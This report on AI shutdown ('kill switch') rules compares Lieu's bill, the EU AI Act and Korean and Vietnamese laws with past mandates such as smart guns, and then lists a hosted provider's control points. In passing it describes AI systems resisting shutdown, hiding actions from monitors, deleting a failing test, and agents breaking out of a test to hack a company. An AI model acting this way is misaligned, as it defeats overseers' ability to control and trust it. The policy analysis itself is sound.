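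| Seat-belt interlock, 1973 | Carmakers: ignition lock linked to front belts | Yes, but little tested | Fixed date: August 1973 | Nobody; automatic | Every start, for the seven in ten who did not wear belts | Belt use doubled, then Congress barred the rule in 1974 |
| Clipper chip, 1993 | Nobody; the government promoted a chip for secure phones | Yes | No duty on private buyers | Investigators with both halves of the key | None that a caller would notice | Few sales; abandoned by 1996 |
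| Microstamping, 2007 and 2023 | Pistol makers at first, dealers under the new law: engraved firing pins | Prototypes, but no pistol on sale | Finding on patents; now findings on viability and availability | Nobody; automatic | None when firing; fewer new models in shops | No pistols under the first law; new duty possible from 2028 |
| Smartphone lock, 2014 | Phone makers: lock that disables a stolen phone | Yes, since 2013 | Fixed date: July 2015 | The owner | Rare, and owners could opt out | Adopted nationwide; thefts fell in some cities |
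| Impaired-driving prevention, 2021 | Carmakers: passive detection that can limit driving | No passive product on sale | A federal rule, due in November 2024 | Nobody; automatic | A check on every trip; wrongful stops depend on accuracy | No proposed rule by October 2026 |

### Which features go with success?

Working versions of all four devices that reached users existed before the government acted. Two of the devices still failed, so having a working product seems to help a mandate start but does not ensure that it lasts.

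Devices were also installed where the duty had a fixed date, but not where it depended on an official finding or a further rule. This is weaker evidence for fixed dates than it seems, because legislators are more willing to set one when the product already exists. The impaired-driving law did set a deadline, but only for the regulator, and carmakers lost nothing when that deadline passed. A railway that ran an illegal train, by contrast, owed a $100 penalty and might lose traffic to its competitors.

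Of the factors in the table, who controlled the device and who benefited from it best separate the successes from the failures among the four devices that reached users. The engineer and the phone's owner wanted their devices to work and decided when to use them, and those devices took hold. The interlock, which overruled the driver, and Clipper, which let investigators listen to the caller, failed. The name "kill switch" seems to have mattered less. ABC7 News used it for the phone lock too, and found that even people who had never heard of the law liked the lock.

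These six cases can suggest a pattern but not prove one, because they were chosen for their resemblance to smart guns or AI shutdown rules, and a different six might suggest a different one. The two successes also share nearly every favourable feature, so we can't tell from them which features mattered. The pattern has clear exceptions too. In 1970 Congress ordered cuts of about 90% in the main pollutants from cars before carmakers had the technology to achieve them. Carmakers needed extensions and weaker interim limits, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975.

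Air bags are a closer comparison with the interlock, because the same agency promoted both in the same decade to protect the same people. In a 1978 survey that the Transportation Research Board cites, Americans preferred automatic crash protection to rules that forced people to wear belts, by two to one. Air bags work without any action by the driver, and they are now in every new car, though that took about 20 years. The public's dislike of compulsion did not last. By 1992, states with 93% of the population required people to wear belts, and by 2004 three-quarters of Americans wore them.

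Low initial demand may not prevent a device from taking hold either. *Technologies of Violence* describes NHTSA research that found people who had never used a rear-view camera valued it far less than people who had. NHTSA made the cameras compulsory. People who have used smart guns might likewise value them more, but a bad lock could leave an owner unable to fire the gun, whereas a driver can ignore a bad camera.

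Microstamping is the best test of how much blame New Jersey's trigger clause deserves. Under California's 2007 law, launching a microstamping pistol would not have set off a ban on other pistols, because the requirement took effect only once the state found the technology free of patent restrictions. Makers still refused to build one, both before that finding and for ten years after it. So removing the penalty on the first seller was not enough to create a market, at least while companies could keep selling their old models. From 2028, California may ban the sale of newly made pistols without microstamping, whether or not a major gunmaker has agreed to build pistols with it.

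## What do current laws and bills require of AI systems?

A rule about stopping AI systems can require a company to have the capability to stop its system, which it must build and maintain. It can also give someone the legal authority to stop the system or to order the company to do so. Each is weak without the other, because a company with an off switch may choose never to use it, and if a company has no way to carry out a shutdown order, the regulator can only punish it afterwards.

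New Jersey's 2002 law required smart-gun technology but left authority over it with the gun's owner. The AI Kill Switch Act would require shutdown controls in AI systems and give the federal government authority over them. Laws already passed in Europe and Asia differ in which capabilities they require and who has authority over them.

### Which companies would the bill cover?

The full text on Lieu's website is a U.S. House of Representatives draft dated 13 July 2026, ten days before he introduced the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the introduced version and gives the same thresholds, reporting deadline and maximum penalties. Perez lists the same four shutdown capabilities. Smaller details could have changed in those ten days.

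The draft applies to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company running the system must also offer it to others, for example as a hosted service, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates' revenue. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. A lawyer interviewed by TechTarget called the revenue threshold "very, very high" and expected few companies to reach it.

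The revenue test uses the previous year's revenue, so it may miss new models. Suppose a company releases a system in March 2027 and earns $2 billion from it by December. The company earned nothing from that system in 2026, so the bill would not cover the system until January 2028, when the company may already have replaced it. The gap disappears if successive versions count as one system, but the draft doesn't specify whether they do.

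The cost test could weaken as computing gets cheaper. A training run of 40 million chip-hours costs $120 million at $3 an hour but $80 million at $2. If the Secretary of Homeland Security applied the latest prices, the bill would no longer cover some systems as powerful as those it covered before.

The Secretary could close both gaps when updating the definitions, which the draft requires within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports that the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, would do this work. CISA would have to consider the burden on small businesses, what the systems can do and how companies make their model weights available. The weights are the numbers learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

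### The four capabilities and the gentler measures

The shutdown rule, also due within 90 days, would require each company to be able to stop inference, end users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The power to suspend would extend to any "use pattern" that the company or the Secretary has identified as a risk, which could cover every account that sends a certain kind of hacking request. The risk can be a serious incident or just a breach of the company's terms of service. But the Secretary has express power to order a suspension only after a serious incident has occurred, so companies would have to build more suspension controls than the government could order them to use.

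The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, matched to how severe and immediate the risk is. A company might slow the system's responses, limit its users or computing power, disable one of its abilities, or move operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the ability to throttle a system as a requirement, but under the draft the Secretary need only consider requiring it. The Secretary would also have to consider the risk that a measure would disrupt critical infrastructure.

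The draft sets no time limit for a shutdown to take effect and does not require companies to test their controls. The Secretary could add both requirements to the rule. The department would also have to publish voluntary standards for shutdowns, but these are due 180 days after enactment, three months after the compulsory rule.

Companies would not be required to have any of the four capabilities until the rule existed. The 2021 law on impaired driving also made its requirement depend on a later rule, and the regulator is now two years past the original deadline. If Homeland Security were equally late, it could still order shutdowns, because the bill grants that power directly, but companies would not yet be required to have the means to carry them out.

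### What counts as a covered incident?

The Secretary could order a shutdown only after a "covered incident". The draft lists four kinds, all of which must happen outside structured testing:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
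- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second kind requires harm, so the government could act before anyone had died or lost money. The first does not specify who interferes, so it might cover an employee who blocked a shutdown as well as a system that resisted one.

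Loss of control is the broadest of the four. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes it as a "risky action" that the developer did not intend, but the draft's general definition does not mention risk. Suppose a programmer asks an AI system to fix a fault, and it deletes the test that reveals the fault. The system has arguably pursued an unintended goal. Read literally, the definition would make this a covered incident, and the company would have 15 days to report it. A popular coding tool might produce many such cases every day.

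The drafters seem to have had more serious behaviour in mind, since the definition's examples include disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, removing safety restrictions, subverting a shutdown mechanism and gaining unauthorised access to the system's own weights. CISA could limit reporting to cases like these, but the bill would be clearer if the definition did so.

The exclusion for testing may leave out one of the events that Lieu cited in support of the bill. Two days before he introduced it, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in an internal test had broken out and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside the test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Lieu could reply that the test was no longer structured once the agents had escaped, and the draft defines red-teaming (testing by simulated attack) as taking place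 in "a controlled environment". Even then, the bill would not cover the unreleased model, because it applies only to systems that a company offers to others.

### The order, the appeal and the penalties

Lieu's office says the power is for stopping a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". But the draft requires the Secretary to determine first that a covered incident "has occurred", after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The action ordered must be proportionate to the incident. Companies have up to 15 days to report an incident, so in an emergency the government might have to learn of it from someone else.

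A company that receives an order must carry it out and confirm that it has. It must also preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the automatic records of what the system did), and notify operators and users where practicable. The department must then verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or similar means, and report to Congress.

Suppose the Secretary orders a shutdown at noon on 1 March. The company has until noon on 3 March to ask for reconsideration. If it takes that long, the Secretary has until 8 March to answer, and the request is considered denied if there is no answer. The system stays off throughout, so a mistaken order could last a week before the department had to reconsider it. The company also has until 30 April to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order. The draft does not specify whether the court may suspend the order in the meantime.

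After a hearing, the Secretary could fine a company up to $2 million a day for an ordinary violation, such as failing to maintain the four capabilities, and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. Even the higher fine might not deter the largest companies on its own. It comes to $7.3 billion over a year, so a company earning more than that from a system could lose more revenue by shutting it down than it would pay in fines for refusing. But the Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court, and defying a judge would carry further risks.

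A separate provision in Lieu's draft bill could weaken the duty to keep a working switch. If a technical defect causes a violation and the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it, the bill treats the violation as if it had not happened. Read literally, this would cover a switch that failed on the day the Secretary ordered a shutdown. The bill also would not require anyone to check a company's off switch before the government needed it, whereas New Jersey's Attorney General had to establish that a smart gun was reliable before it could count as one.

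In late November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. House Democrats had just elected Lieu to chair their caucus, and he wanted Congress to pass the bill before its session ended. If Congress does not pass it by early January 2027, the bill will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, planned to introduce his own kill-switch bill, but there was no timetable for a vote on it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

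### The European Union: a button for the user, a recall power for the state

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires a stop capability only in high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or critical infrastructure. Under Article 14, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must enable a human overseer to interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The overseer works for the deployer, the organisation using the system. Article 14 therefore provides both the capability to stop a system and the authority to do so, but gives that authority to a private person. Perez points out that no public body may use this control.

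The button must halt the system "in a safe state", a term the Act does not define. Stopping a tool that screens job applications may only leave the applications unread, but software that balances a power grid might need an operator to take over before it stops.

Article 26 requires a deployer to suspend use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk. The deployer must also inform the market surveillance authority (the national regulator) and either the provider or the distributor. Deployers can already stop using a system, so the article creates a duty without requiring any new capability. Perez objects that the deployer also judges whether the duty has arisen. A bank that depends on a credit-scoring system has a reason to decide that the risk is not serious enough to require suspension.

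If national regulators find that a high-risk system presents a risk, they can require the company responsible to withdraw or recall it, but the company may have up to 15 working days to comply. The Act defines a recall to include "disabling the use" of a system, so this power can apply to one that is already running.

Responsibility can also move away from the company best able to stop the system. Suppose a recruitment firm puts its own name on a high-risk hiring tool that an AI company built and still runs. The firm becomes the provider and takes over the duty to supply a stop button. The AI company must still give the firm information and reasonable technical access, but Perez notes that under the Act this help is for checking legal compliance, not for stopping the system.

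For general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power concerns whether the model is on the market, and the article doesn't require the provider to build in a shutdown control. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice commit to taking the same steps themselves if they judge a model's risks unacceptable.

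The Commission has had its Article 93 power since 2 August 2026. The 2024 Act set the same date for Articles 14 and 26 to apply to most high-risk systems, and 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the dates for these two articles to as late as December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, so the stop button may not be required yet.

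### Korea and Vietnam: orders without a required switch

South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has included an "emergency shutdown" since 2020. The head of any central government agency can request one to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the developer or provider must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, and a company that hasn't built it might argue that this gives it good cause not to comply. Perez also doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the government and no institution is dedicated to using it.

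Korea's newer Framework Act on AI took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to manage risks and respond to safety accidents, and those offering high-impact AI must assign people to oversee it. The minister can order a company to stop violating these duties, but only after an investigation. Such an order might force the company to stop offering a system, though the Act does not expressly require the system to have a shutdown function.

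Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence has been in force since 1 March 2026, and Perez considers its allocation of responsibilities the most complete of any national law in his survey. After a serious incident, developers and providers must use technical measures to fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. State agencies can also require a suspension or recall when necessary, whether or not the company has already acted. Like Korea's law, it does not expressly require a switch, but a provider would need some way to suspend its system to comply.

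Systems already running in Vietnam when the law took effect have 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. During that time the authorities can have a system suspended if they decide it poses a risk of serious harm, even if no incident has occurred.

| Rule | Must the system have a way to stop it? | Who has authority to stop it? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes, four capabilities | Homeland Security, after a covered incident | Bill in House committee |
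| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, a stop button or similar | The deployer's human overseer | Original date August 2026; delay proposed |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | No | The deployer, which must suspend its own use | Original date August 2026; delay proposed |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | No | The European Commission, over a model's availability | Since August 2026 |
| Korea, Intelligent Informatization Act | Recommended only | The head of any central agency | In force |
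| Korea, AI Act | Not expressly | The science minister, to end a violation | Since January 2026 |
| Vietnam, AI Law | Not expressly | State agencies; providers must also act | Since March 2026 |

### Seven of forty

Perez searched forty instruments for binding requirements to stop an AI system and found them in only seven: the EU's AI Act, the two Korean laws, Vietnam's law, two Chinese regulations and California's AI Transparency Act. Only the EU Act, Korea's older law and Vietnam's law apply to a system in operation. The Chinese regulations let officials suspend a service, mainly to control information. California's law applies when a business modifies a licensed AI system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated. The provider must then revoke the licence within 96 hours, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

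The figure of seven out of forty understates how common these laws are. Perez's forty include technical standards, company policies and international principles that were never binding, and he counts thirteen similar American statutes on companion chatbots separately. Counting those statutes as one entry reduces the total to 28. Sixteen of the 28 are national or regional, and seven of those contain a binding requirement. The finding that only three apply to a running system holds however the others are counted.

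Perez also left out laws that regulate an existing activity such as driving, even where they apply to AI. Texas, for instance, can suspend the authorisation of an unsafe self-driving vehicle. Governments can also use laws written for other purposes. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department's export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models.

No AI-specific American law gives a public authority the power to stop a running system. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls, but neither lets the state interrupt the model. According to Perez, Lieu's bill is the first American proposal to grant that power. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a shutdown capability but would not have given a public authority the power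 to stop a system.

Perez examined 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm to find out whether the technology or the authority to stop a system is more often missing. In 632 of them, nobody stopped the system, but someone could have if the missing technology or authority had been in place. Legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 of these cases and technology in 126. But two language models did most of the classification, and Perez's rules classed harms from deepfakes on online platforms as gaps in authority. Someone who thought the main obstacle was the difficulty of screening such content would class many of them as gaps in technology.

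The pattern was reversed for AI agents, systems that act over many steps with little supervision. Technology was missing in 30 of the 35 agent cases. This supports Lieu's decision to require a capability as well as grant authority, but the support is limited because 23 of the 30 cases involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents.

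## Would an AI shutdown rule discourage developers as the gun law did?

An AI shutdown rule probably wouldn't discourage developers as the gun law did, at least from building the basic ability to shut a system down. New Jersey's ban on ordinary handguns would take effect only after someone delivered a smart gun, so opponents could prevent the ban by preventing the delivery. The AI Kill Switch Act's duty would begin at a deadline, which no developer could postpone by declining to build a switch. Some of the bill's details could still leave a company worse off for building a better control than its competitors have.

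### What starts each duty

New Jersey's countdown could start only after a maker had delivered "at least one production model" to a dealer in any state. The U.S. House draft of Lieu's bill would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to issue the shutdown rule within 90 days of enactment. The rule would bind every company above the bill's thresholds, whether or not anyone had improved on existing controls.

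The Secretary might miss the deadline, as the Secretary of Transportation did with the impaired-driving rule, and companies might encourage delay by claiming that the technology was not ready. That claim would be hard to make about hosted models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, and the company disabled both for everyone.

### The launch model with a fixed date

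In the earlier invented example about smart guns, a maker expected its launch to bring $4 million in profit and a boycott to cost it $2 million. New Jersey's clause raised the boycott's cost to $8 million and added a reward worth $2 million on average. Suppose instead that the maker is an AI company deciding whether to build a shutdown control, and that the legal duty to include one starts on a fixed date.

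The cost of the boycott goes back to $2 million, because punishing the first company to build the control would no longer keep the duty from starting, and opponents of the duty would have no reason to join in. The $2 million reward also disappears, but a company that refuses to build the control now faces fines, set here at $10 million. The table adds a case in which customers care less about the control and it earns only $1 million.

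| Rule | Build, if the control earns $4 million | Build, if it earns $1 million | Don't build |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mandate | Gain $2 million | Lose $1 million | $0 |
| First delivery starts the duty | Lose $2 million | Lose $5 million | $0 |
| Duty starts on a fixed date | Gain $2 million | Lose $1 million | Lose $10 million |

With a fixed date, the company builds the control even if few customers want it. The actual fines could be far larger than in this example. At $2 million a day, they would reach $730 million in a year, more than the $500 million in revenue that brings a company under the bill. Most fines would probably be lower, because the Secretary would have to consider a company's culpability and good-faith efforts.

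A fixed date would not have made New Jersey's law work. If the legislature had banned ordinary handguns starting in 2006, there would have been no smart guns to replace them, and the state would have had to postpone the ban or leave gun shops with almost nothing to sell. The AI bill can set a date because companies can already shut down the models they host.

### Could a better control count against its maker?

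The bill would require a company to have a shutdown switch, but the company would have a weaker incentive to build a good one, and in some cases an incentive not to.

The Secretary could order a shutdown after certain incidents, including when a system conceals its actions "from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism". A company has to report such an incident only once it "becomes aware" of it. Suppose two companies' systems each conceal something ten times a year. The company with good monitoring catches and reports nine cases, while the one with poor monitoring catches and reports one. The more careful company has given the government nine grounds for an order against it, and it may look more dangerous.

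The bill's incident-reporting rule is the part most like New Jersey's trigger clause, though it penalizes the company rather than limiting what other people can buy. The bill weakens the incentive to avoid finding incidents by excluding those found in structured testing, exempting reports from public-records laws, and requiring the Secretary to consider voluntary disclosure when setting a fine. A minimum monitoring standard would help more, because companies could no longer avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them.

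The emergency power also gives companies a good reason to build more precise controls. Anthropic disabled its models for everyone in June because it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", Roll Call reported. Suppose a company earns $10 million a day from a system, and 5% of that comes from a dangerous kind of use. Shutting the system down for a week would cost $70 million, but blocking only the dangerous use for the week would cost $3.5 million. The bill requires orders to be proportionate, so a company that could block only that use would have a strong case for doing so instead of shutting down the whole system.

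Some other AI rules depend on what is technically possible. Under Article 8 of the EU's AI Act, companies must take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art" when meeting the requirements for high-risk systems, including the stop button. Article 50 requires companies to make their labelling of AI-generated content reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". A company could reason that if it demonstrates a better control, regulators will expect that control in all its products.

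Still, one company's demonstration may not make a technique "generally acknowledged", so the first company to demonstrate one takes less risk than the first smart-gun seller did. It might benefit if regulators later expect the technique from competitors that haven't developed it. The risk is greater for a company with a promising prototype and many older systems that would be expensive to upgrade. Lieu's draft has no feasibility condition for the four basic capabilities, but the Secretary must reissue the shutdown rule every year and could tighten it after seeing what one company had achieved.

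### Staying under the thresholds

The draft covers a company that earns "not less than $500,000,000 in gross revenue from such technology" in the previous calendar year. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year and the company keeps 20% of its revenue as profit. If it expected to earn $520 million, it would give up about $4 million in profit by holding revenue at $499 million, and save $20 million. If it expected to earn $600 million, it would give up slightly more than it saved. Only companies just above the threshold would have a reason to shrink, and a fast-growing company would soon lose that reason.

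Developers may have an easier way to avoid the rule. Read literally, the words "such technology" seem to require that the $500 million come from a single AI system, so a company earning $400 million from each of three systems might not be covered.

The other threshold applies to systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million. A company might stay under it by spending $95 million on training and then improving results by using more computing each time the system answers. The draft does not clearly count that later computing as development. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, a commentary opposing the bill, calls revenue and computing power poor measures of how dangerous an AI agent is.

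A company could also avoid the duty by letting people download its model instead of hosting it. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year amid ongoing* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), a CNBC report, Lieu confirmed that the bill as written would not affect these open-weight models. Few companies would give up hosting revenue just to escape the duty, but the exemption would give those already undecided about releasing their weights one more reason to do so.

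Updating the definitions every year limits these tactics. The Secretary must "update by rule the definitions" of covered companies and technology, so a company that stays just under a threshold one year may be covered the next. The factors the Secretary must weigh include the need to cover work that could advance capabilities in cybersecurity or in chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but not the quality of a company's shutdown controls. Improving those controls therefore doesn't make a company more likely to be covered, although the Secretary may add other factors. The yearly updates also create uncertainty, particularly for smaller companies that can't tell a year ahead whether they will need to comply.

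### One jurisdiction's rule, another's products

Under New Jersey's clause, a sale in Idaho could start a ban in New Jersey. The revenue test in Lieu's bill is slightly similar because it counts gross revenue without limiting it to American customers. Sales in Japan could push a company over the bill's threshold, but the rule would then cover only that company, so its competitors and their customers would have no reason to stop the sales.

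AI rules more often affect places outside their jurisdiction because companies prefer to run one version of a product. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign companies "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". Nicastro's *Strangling AI, One State at a Time* cites Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who complains that a California rule on automated decisions forced companies to redesign products nationwide. California's phone locks also spread this way, and the result was popular. A company can also withhold a product from a strict jurisdiction, as gunmakers did with newer pistols in California.

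Congress may limit what states can add. According to Broadband Breakfast, the FRONTIER Act, a competing bipartisan bill, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Shutdown controls are not among those subjects. In November one of the bill's sponsors published an outline that would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one, but no new bill text had followed by the end of the month. Lieu also wants federal rules to set a minimum.

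### Who supports a shutdown rule?

The bill's supporters include the AI policy advocacy groups AI Policy Network, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ControlAI and the Alliance for Secure AI. In the announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argued that no current law guarantees a company can shut down a system that gets out of control. ControlAI's Connor Leahy supported the bill but wanted more done about the risk of human extinction.

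In *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch before disaster*, Lieu (2026) compared the power to order a shutdown with the government's powers to recall contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars. He objected that the Commerce Department had to improvise in June with an export law whose only options were inaction and "a shutdown felt around the world".

No major developer seems to have publicly endorsed or opposed Lieu's bill. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment when he introduced it, according to *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation. Trump and Congress are not rushing* (PBS News, 2026) reported that by September technology executives were calling for AI regulation in general.

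OpenAI and Anthropic took positions on California's SB 1047, which included a shutdown requirement. In August 2024 OpenAI wrote to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, that such rules belonged at the federal level and that the bill could drive companies out of California. Anthropic told the governor that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Because the bill had many other provisions, we can't infer from either letter how the company would view a shutdown rule alone.

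### What does the 86% poll measure?

Lieu often cites a poll in which 86% of voters wanted a guaranteed off switch. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters from online panels in June 2026. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the exact statement: "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems." Respondents could agree, disagree or say they were not sure.

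The poll statement does not mention a cost, a law or who would control the switch. The two statements before it on the questionnaire were about losing control of AI and about AI smarter than humans, which may have made people more likely to agree. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) acknowledges that the institute did not specify a mechanism. Lieu's office overstated the result when it announced that 86% supported requiring "this exact kind" of capability.

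Support was lower when the same poll included critics' objections. Government safety testing, for example, got 59% after respondents read that it might slow American AI development and give the government too much influence. This was a different policy, so the 27-point gap doesn't measure how much the objections reduced support.

Other surveys suggest that people support AI safety rules but are less sure who should be in charge. Gallup found that 80% of Americans wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 80% supported letting the federal government block the release of a risky system, but only 49% thought the government should generally have the final say in a safety dispute with a company, and 35% were unsure.

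None of these respondents had to pay for anything. Far more gun owners wanted shops to offer smart guns than said they expected to buy one. AI users may likewise favour a shutdown rule without choosing a product because it has a shutdown control.

### Do reliable brakes help adoption?

Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, said that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". He expects developers who can shut down their agents to win customers in riskier markets.

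In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Monique Bhargava, a technology lawyer at Reed Smith, says some companies already ask AI vendors for kill-switch terms in their contracts because they can't unplug a system that runs elsewhere. These requests are better evidence of demand than a poll. But these customers want to be able to stop a system themselves, while Lieu's bill would give the government the power to order a shutdown.

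Foreign customers may see that power as a reason to buy elsewhere. After the June order, European politicians complained that Washington could cut off technology their countries depended on. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, as saying that British hospitals had been piloting a model that a foreign government then switched off. The following month, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to counter talk of a "kill switch", according to The Next Web's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to play down fears of a tech* (2026).

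However, as Chavez (2026) points out in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, the government can already cut off foreign customers through sanctions and export controls. He wants the government to commit to acting only on narrow grounds, with advance notice and by the least disruptive means. Lieu's bill would impose some of these limits through its list of incidents and its proportionality test. But it would leave the older powers in place, so foreign customers would have little reason to feel safer.

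In the launch model, lost foreign sales are part of the cost of retaliation. Unlike the boycott of Smith & Wesson, they would affect all the large American developers, so a company could not avoid them by refusing to improve its controls. Foreign developers and companies below the threshold would benefit.

### The strongest objections

The CyberScoop commentary argues that a required kill switch is a deliberate weakness that attackers will try to exploit. It compares the switch to the Clipper chip but concedes that Clipper exposed private messages, while a kill switch could take systems offline. An attacker who gained control of the switch could disrupt banks or water systems that rely on AI.

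This objection is strongest if the rule leads companies to build a new remote channel for the government. The draft bill doesn't require one, because the Secretary would order the company to act. A company that hosts its model also already needs protected ways to turn it off. But the bill might make those controls more complex and more attractive to attackers, and it sets no security standard for them.

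Cost is harder to assess. Bhargava expects opposition because the controls are "costly and burdensome" and some existing technology lacks them, but she gives no figure. The technology trade group NetChoice worried more broadly about SB 1047's effect on innovation. Its *Flicking the Kill Switch on California's AI Leadership* argued that safety science was too immature to support detailed requirements. That is a fair criticism of requiring companies to prove that nothing can go wrong, but a weaker one of requiring them to be able to turn off their own servers.

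The concern about government power is more serious. CyberScoop's commentary objects that the bill gives the federal cybersecurity agency too much discretion over what counts as a risk. The definition of lost control could cover minor failures, so an administration might find grounds to act against a company it disliked for other reasons. A narrower definition would reduce this danger without weakening the duty to build a switch.

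### Four ways to encourage a better control

A legislature that wants companies to go beyond a basic switch has several options, and each rewards the first company differently.

| Policy | What the first company gains from a better control | How the control could hurt it |
|---|---|---|
| Duty from a fixed date | Avoids fines, but earns nothing extra for exceeding the minimum | Regulators may raise the minimum |
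| Duty to offer the control | Access to customers who want it | If its product starts the duty, others may blame it |
| Public purchasing | Government contracts | It may build the control and then win no contract |
| Liability for harm | Pays less in damages | Lawyers may use it as evidence that older products were unsafe |

A duty to offer could require every AI provider to sell a version that customers can stop themselves. If the duty took effect when the first product was approved, as in New Jersey's 2019 law, a developer might refuse to apply for approval, as Biofire did. A fixed start date would avoid that. But customers will pay mainly for protection against their own losses, and a runaway system may harm people who never bought it.

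Public purchasing can reward the first company to develop a better control without restricting what other buyers can choose. If the control costs $30 million to develop, and a government contract open only to systems that have it would bring $40 million in profit before that cost, the company gains $10 million even if nobody else wants the control. This incentive depends on a government commitment to buy. The federal smart-gun specifications of 2016 came with no such commitment, so manufacturers could not use them to secure financing.

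Liability rewards improvements that no regulator has thought of. If a control reduces the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 1%, a company that would have to pay for the accident saves an average of $10 million a year. In practice it may save less because, as Bhargava notes, it is hard to prove whether the model, the customer's data or the way people managed the system caused the harm. Reason reports an objection from Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute to the AI LEAD Act, which would make developers strictly liable for "unreasonably dangerous" AI, even if they had been careful. Barkley argues that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, exists because researchers were free to release imperfect models.

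Liability could also make AI developers wary of adding shutdown controls to one system, just as gunmakers feared that a lock on one model would make their others look defective. That risk is greatest where courts ask whether a safer design was available, since the first company to build one creates evidence against its own older systems. The risk would largely disappear under strict liability for all harm, because the company would owe damages for harm from those systems whether or not a safer design existed.

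A fixed deadline suits a basic AI shutdown switch, which companies can already build. Government purchasing is a safer way to encourage controls that nobody has yet shown to work, because if a control proves unreliable, the government has wasted some money but hasn't forced everyone else to use it.

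## What changes when an AI system runs on its provider's servers?

When an AI model runs on its provider's servers, the provider receives every request and can refuse, slow or stop it, whereas a gunmaker loses contact with a gun once a dealer has sold it. AI companies therefore had working off switches before any law required them, but two incidents in the summer of 2026 showed that companies can fail to use them effectively.

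### From request to answer

The users of a hosted model never hold a copy of it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that the weights of a model offered over a network never leave the company's servers. Providers differ in the details, but a request typically goes through these steps:

1. The user's software sends the request with a login or key that identifies the account. The provider can refuse requests from an account it has suspended.
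2. The provider's system compares the account's recent use with its limit. It can make the user wait, or refuse the request until the limit resets.
3. A classifier, a smaller AI system that looks for signs of misuse, checks the request. The provider can block the request or send it to a weaker model.
4. The request goes to machines that hold the model's weights. The provider can withdraw the model, substitute another version or assign fewer chips to it, which slows every answer.
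5. The model produces its answer a piece at a time. It may decline if the provider has trained it to refuse such requests, and the provider can cut the answer off partway if a classifier detects something harmful in it.
6. If the model is working as an agent, its answer may be an instruction to send an email or run some code. A separate program has to carry this out, and whoever controls that program can block the action.
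7. The provider may keep a record of the exchange, search the records for patterns of misuse and close the accounts responsible.

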